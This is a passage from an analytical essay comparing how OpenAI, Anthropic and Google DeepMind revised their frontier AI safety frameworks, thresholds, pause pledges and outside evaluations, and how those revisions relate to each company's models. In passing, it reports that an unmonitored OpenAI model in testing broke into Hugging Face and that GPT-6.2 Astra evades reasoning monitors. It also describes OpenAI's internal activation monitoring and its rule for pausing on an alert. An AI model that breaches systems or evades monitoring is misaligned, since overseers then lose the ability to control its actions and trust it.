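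The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If anyone can already download an unprotected model that is just as dangerous, strict limits on OpenAI's model inconvenience its users and stop few attackers. But it becomes a problem when several companies reason the same way. Suppose one unprotected model leads to ten serious attempted attacks a year, and a second adds only one because most attackers already use the first. The second company can call its contribution small, and so can the third and fourth. Yet if the first company later restored its safeguards, most of the ten attempts would move to the other models.

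The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also weak when the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would meet it. Most of the protection comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when explaining its decision to release Astra.

Anthropic's commitments work in the other direction and describe when competitors' behaviour would oblige it to do more:

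- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay if necessary.
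- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A model is "highly capable" here if it has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model that could help design a new pathogen would not trigger either promise to delay unless it could also automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

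Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is also when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic, which gave up an earlier and broader pledge to pause, says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases that its commitments don't cover. If it went ahead largely because of what its rivals were doing, it would need the approval of its board and trust, and would have to publish its comparison with those rivals. These requirements constrain it, but less than a duty to stop would. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

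### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it, but that employees were using it heavily for coding and other work. A model withheld from customers can still speed up research inside the company. One critic told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it did not commit to an internal pause while others slowed down.

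Anthropic took a step of this kind on 30 November, when Amodei announced in his essay that the company had put off pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve its models' alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security work, and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

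The essay describes other delays that are easy to confuse with this one. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. It had also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson treats the six weeks as a release delay, but other reports, including Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describe the paused releases and the postponed training separately.

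Postponing pre-training is unusual because the company acts before it has a model to test. Once a model exists, employees may be using it and someone could steal it before tests show that it has reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities. A company that delays training until its security is ready avoids that period of exposure.

Six weeks is a meaningful delay in a field where, as Amodei points out, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It also came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, when the company had new shareholders to satisfy. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November, and no rule in its policy required the delay. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, which is also for Anthropic's executives to judge.

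Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. This changes little while new generations arrive months apart. If they arrived every four weeks, the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, the wait would lengthen each cycle from four weeks to six.

### Outside checks

Companies have so far made most of these decisions on evidence that only they could see. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers receive a Risk Report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment publicly. They assess the reasoning, the level of risk and whether the public version leaves out anything important. Anthropic can't stop them from criticising the company, though it can stop them from disclosing confidential information.

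The review is compulsory only when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Otherwise, it depends on Anthropic or a request from its trust. The company also commissions a yearly check of whether it followed its own procedures, but the check does not cover whether its decisions were right.

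Since October, outside evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators.

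This is a large improvement on a three-day test of a nearly finished model, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can examine enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he calls the arrangement a pilot and points out that Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks get whole teams of examiners. Bank examiners are also backed by a regulator that can give orders, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Publication may still change a decision if customers, employees or investors care about the result.

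The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and other leading companies signed in September, includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company could withdraw without a legal penalty.

State laws are firmer but mostly require disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, although New York's law takes effect only on 1 January 2027. California can already seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks the framework it publishes under the state's law. OpenAI's framework under that law is the Frontier Governance Framework, but its promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, so the state probably could not enforce that promise.

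Illinois's audit law moves towards compulsory outside checks. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy could approve a company whose policy is weak.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

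Amodei wants American law to go further and let regulators block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. He considered slowing development either by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research or by banning them from training or deploying models above certain thresholds without matching safeguards. He prefers the ban because it would let a company move faster by making its models safer. This was still a proposal in December 2026.

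## Why have the categories and thresholds been revised?

A law that banned training above a threshold, as Amodei proposes, would need a threshold that companies couldn't rewrite themselves. They often rewrite their current ones. Since September 2023, the three companies have published about 15 versions of their frameworks between them:

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
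| 2023 | Beta version (December): four tracked categories | 1.0 (September): numbered safety levels | None |
| 2024 | No new version | 2.0 (October): more flexible rules and less frequent testing | First version (May) |
| 2025 | Version 2 (April): three tracked categories and two thresholds | 2.1 (March): more detailed thresholds; 2.2 (May): narrower security standard | Second version (February); third version (September), which added manipulation |
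| 2026 | Rewrite announced (August) | 3.0 (February): full rewrite; 3.1 and 3.2 (April): clearer wording and more outside review; 3.3 (May): new wording for CB-2; 3.4 (July) | 3.1 (April): Tracked Capability Levels |

An October 2026 news report mentioned a new "version 2.2" of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic dates that version to May 2025.

### Categories that mixed different dangers

OpenAI's 2023 category of "model autonomy" used one scale to rate both a model's ability to improve AI training code and its ability to copy itself to a rented server and earn the money to pay for it. These abilities call for different tests and safeguards. When OpenAI split the category in April 2025, it could define self-improvement by comparison with a human engineer, which would have made no sense for replication.

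The split also let OpenAI demote replication, which was part of the old category, to the research list, where it no longer has a threshold. Mowshowitz warns in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's own list of changes is incomplete.

Anthropic made a similar split in March 2025. It had treated automated research as one danger, but now set one threshold for fully automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating AI progress. These capabilities could arrive years apart, so it made sense to give them different safeguards.

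Google DeepMind has moved partly in the opposite direction. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework links misalignment to automated research, which makes sense because a deceptive model could do far more damage once it ran the company's experiments.

Version 3.1 also gives earlier warning through its Tracked Capability Levels. The previous September, Google DeepMind (2025) had narrowed its Critical Capability Levels to the threats that need the strictest governance, which left less serious harms without a threshold. The Tracked Capability Levels partly filled that gap.

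### Tests that could no longer settle the question

Anthropic originally organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were numbered sets of safeguards. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to adopt the next set. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

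This scheme needed tests that could show when a model had crossed a threshold. The first version also required a safety margin, so that a model that passed the tests would still be below the threshold after a sixfold scale-up. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its methods.

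By 2026, Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as the example, because neither quick tests nor slow laboratory trials had settled the question.

Anthropic could handle this uncertainty internally by adding safeguards as a precaution. But it had also hoped to use each threshold crossing as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. A finding that a model may or may not be dangerous is a weak reason for a rival to spend millions of dollars on safeguards.

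Version 3.0 therefore stopped organising the policy around numbered levels, although ASL-3 is still the name of a set of protections. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals, and it reports publicly on its progress towards them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of the goals, including launching ambitious research projects on information security. The goals are not hard commitments, so Anthropic can miss one without breaking its policy. The Risk Reports suit ambiguous evidence better than a numbered level did, but outsiders now have to judge a long argument instead of checking whether the company applied the right set of safeguards.

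The threshold for automated research changed for the same reason. Two weeks after Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one that resembles the higher of the two Anthropic had set in 2025. A model that could do all of the company's entry-level research, but no more, would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

Anthropic kept much of the old threshold's duty to report on misalignment risks, which now belongs to the separate threshold for misaligned systems.

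### A corrected threat model

In March 2025, Anthropic added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. Since version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, its threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, has depended on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic says the revision better matches the threat model it is concerned about.

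There is a good argument for the new wording. Almost any strong model can substantially help a team of scientists by writing their software, analysing their data and summarising the literature. If every new model crosses a threshold, the threshold no longer shows which of them are unusually dangerous. The new wording focuses on what Anthropic thinks such teams can't get elsewhere.

But CB-2 now depends heavily on the claim that access to specialists is the main bottleneck, and little public evidence supports that claim. If the main bottleneck is time or money, the old wording reflected the danger more accurately.

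### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaced that pledge with the narrower commitments to delay that depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic's reason is that this is a collective-action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on the others. The argument runs roughly as follows:

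1. The safeguards for the most dangerous models may be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.
2. Governments are not providing that help quickly. Anthropic says American policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety has gained little traction at the federal level.
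3. Ambiguous test results make it hard to persuade rivals or governments that the danger is real.
4. Anthropic would therefore eventually have to stop by itself. Less careful companies would continue, and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models.
5. The company could avoid this by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but that would defeat their purpose. It preferred to change the policy openly, before its models reached those levels.

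The fourth step is the most important and the hardest to check. Suppose four rivals would each add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe if Anthropic paused, for a total of 8. If Anthropic continues, it adds 1 point. Continuing is safer only if Anthropic's research and example reduce each rival's contribution by more than 0.25 points. If they reduce it by 0.5 points, the total falls to 7. But if competition from Anthropic makes the rivals hurry and adds 0.25 points to each one's contribution, the total rises to 10.

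Anthropic has some evidence that it has influenced other companies for the better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one, and some companies copied its classifiers for biological weapons. These measures demanded relatively little of companies, though, and Anthropic says that more demanding ones may not spread without government action. It doesn't estimate how much its products speed up the AI race.

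The decision itself is also open to objection. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive, so a company that withdraws the promise as that moment approaches has offered much less protection than it seemed to. Anthropic can reply that leaving in place a promise it expected to break would have been worse. That is a fair defence of its honesty, but it also means outsiders should never have relied on the original pledge as much as its wording suggested they could.

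Later events weaken the claim that it is impractical for a company to stop alone. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic postponed its next training run in November. But these pauses lasted weeks or months, whereas the old pledge could have meant stopping indefinitely if a private company really can't achieve the required security.

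OpenAI had loosened its release rule a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release a model above Medium risk. Under the April 2025 framework, it would consider releasing a High-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a Critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI originally rated each model before and after safeguards. The old rule already let it release a model with High abilities if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to Medium.

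### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI appears not to have published the rewrite it announced on 18 August 2026. Its system card of 17 November still uses the tracked categories and thresholds of April 2025. The company has instead described its new practices in separate posts, which indicate roughly what the rewrite will cover.

The biggest change is likely to be when the rules apply. The 2025 framework focuses on release decisions, but the model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI says the new framework will bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

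Some of these safeguards are specific enough to become written rules, which an outsider could check far more easily than the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk. In training and evaluation runs where a strong model uses tools, programs now examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

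OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post from September, goes further. OpenAI argues that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It wants this documentation to approach the standard of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, but calls that an aspiration. It says it is working on a framework to turn the practices into rules.

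OpenAI may also want a different kind of threshold. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that developers share a set of thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct next token. For example, a model that always gives the correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

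Perplexity is useful as a shared measure because a company can calculate it with little computation during training, before the model has learned to use tools, and without having to settle what "hardened" means. But it doesn't show which dangers a model poses. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly at hacking if one has had months of extra training on it. Companies would also have to use the same test text, keep it out of their training data and allow for differences in how their models divide words into tokens. Perplexity could be a good signal for when to start careful testing, but it can't replace the tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

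OpenAI thinks that to continue past the first shared threshold, a developer should mainly have to show that it can still monitor its model. That would be a demanding condition for OpenAI itself. Its system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than its predecessor does.

### Do companies move thresholds as their models approach them?

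Critics suspect that companies rewrite their rules when the rules become inconvenient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, accuses OpenAI of abandoning promises whenever that suits it. For example, he writes that OpenAI didn't keep its 2023 promise to have independent third parties audit its evaluation results. The 2025 version requires outside testing only when the company thinks a release warrants it. He calls the new wording weaker but more honest.

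Stein-Perlman does not claim that OpenAI raised its thresholds to let particular models through. He thinks parts of the 2025 version were an improvement, especially its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. He also agrees with the removal of the persuasion category, a change Mowshowitz criticised.

Anthropic's change to its ASL-3 security standard is the clearest example of suspicious timing. The standard sets out whom the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights, and it had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, so it no longer had to protect the weights against a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

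The companies defend the revisions mainly by saying that their early thresholds were guesses. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were little more than chat programs, and nobody had tried to measure whether one could replace a researcher. Some guesses were plainly poor. The AI R&D-4 threshold, for example, could have missed a large acceleration in research.

The companies also planned to revise their rules at about this point. Anthropic promised in March 2025 to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. This makes late revisions weaker evidence of bad faith, but it also means that companies settle the most important details when they have a valuable model waiting to be released.

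A reader can assess any revision by asking two questions. Was a model already close to the threshold or standard when the company changed it? And does the company now have to show or do more than before, or less? The main revisions compare like this:

| Revision | Was a model already close? | More or less required? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI splits "model autonomy" (April 2025) | Probably not; its first released model at High for self-improvement came 19 months later | Less for replication |
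| Anthropic narrows its ASL-3 security standard (May 2025) | Yes, Claude Opus 4 | Less |
| Anthropic replaces AI R&D-4 (February 2026) | Yes, Claude Opus 4.6 | Less to stay below the threshold, but more regular reporting |
| Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause (February 2026) | Unclear, because the higher safety levels were mostly undefined | Less |
| Anthropic specifies that *progress* must double, not productivity (April 2026) | Possibly, Claude Mythos Preview | Less, for anyone who had read it the other way |
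| Google DeepMind adds lower thresholds (April 2026) | Yes, for biological and chemical weapons | More |
| Anthropic rewords CB-2 (May 2026) | Yes, Claude Mythos 5 | Probably less |
| OpenAI extends its safeguards to training (August 2026) | Yes, Astra | More |

Late revisions that loosen requirements deserve the most suspicion, and Anthropic has made several. If its early thresholds had simply been inaccurate, some late revisions should have made them stricter. Commercial pressure could explain the pattern. Anthropic may also have deliberately set its first thresholds low, in which case most honest corrections would raise them. The table covers only a few revisions and can't distinguish between these explanations.

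Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold the month after rewording that threshold, but the model might have crossed one based on substantial help. But crossing it would not have forced Anthropic to stop developing the model, so the company had less to gain from the change than the timing suggests.

OpenAI's recent decisions count against the most cynical view of the revisions. While rewriting its framework, it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity under the existing wording, though it could have waited for the new version. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a model it released. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, praised it for admitting this.

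Companies could remove much of the doubt about a revision's effect by judging the next model they release under both the old and the new wording, and publishing both results. This would take little extra work, because the same test results could be used for both judgements. If Anthropic had done this for Mythos 5, readers would know whether the new wording of CB-2 changed the outcome. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies showing the changes for several of its smaller updates, but its version list has none for the full rewrite of February 2026.

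OpenAI's rewrite will come late for cybersecurity, because its models have already reached Critical, the highest threshold. Its value therefore depends on whether it requires more of OpenAI. It would if it included a published standard for how well safeguards must work at Critical. Redefining "hardened" so that Astra returned to High would weaken the requirements, unless OpenAI also made the safeguards for High much stronger.
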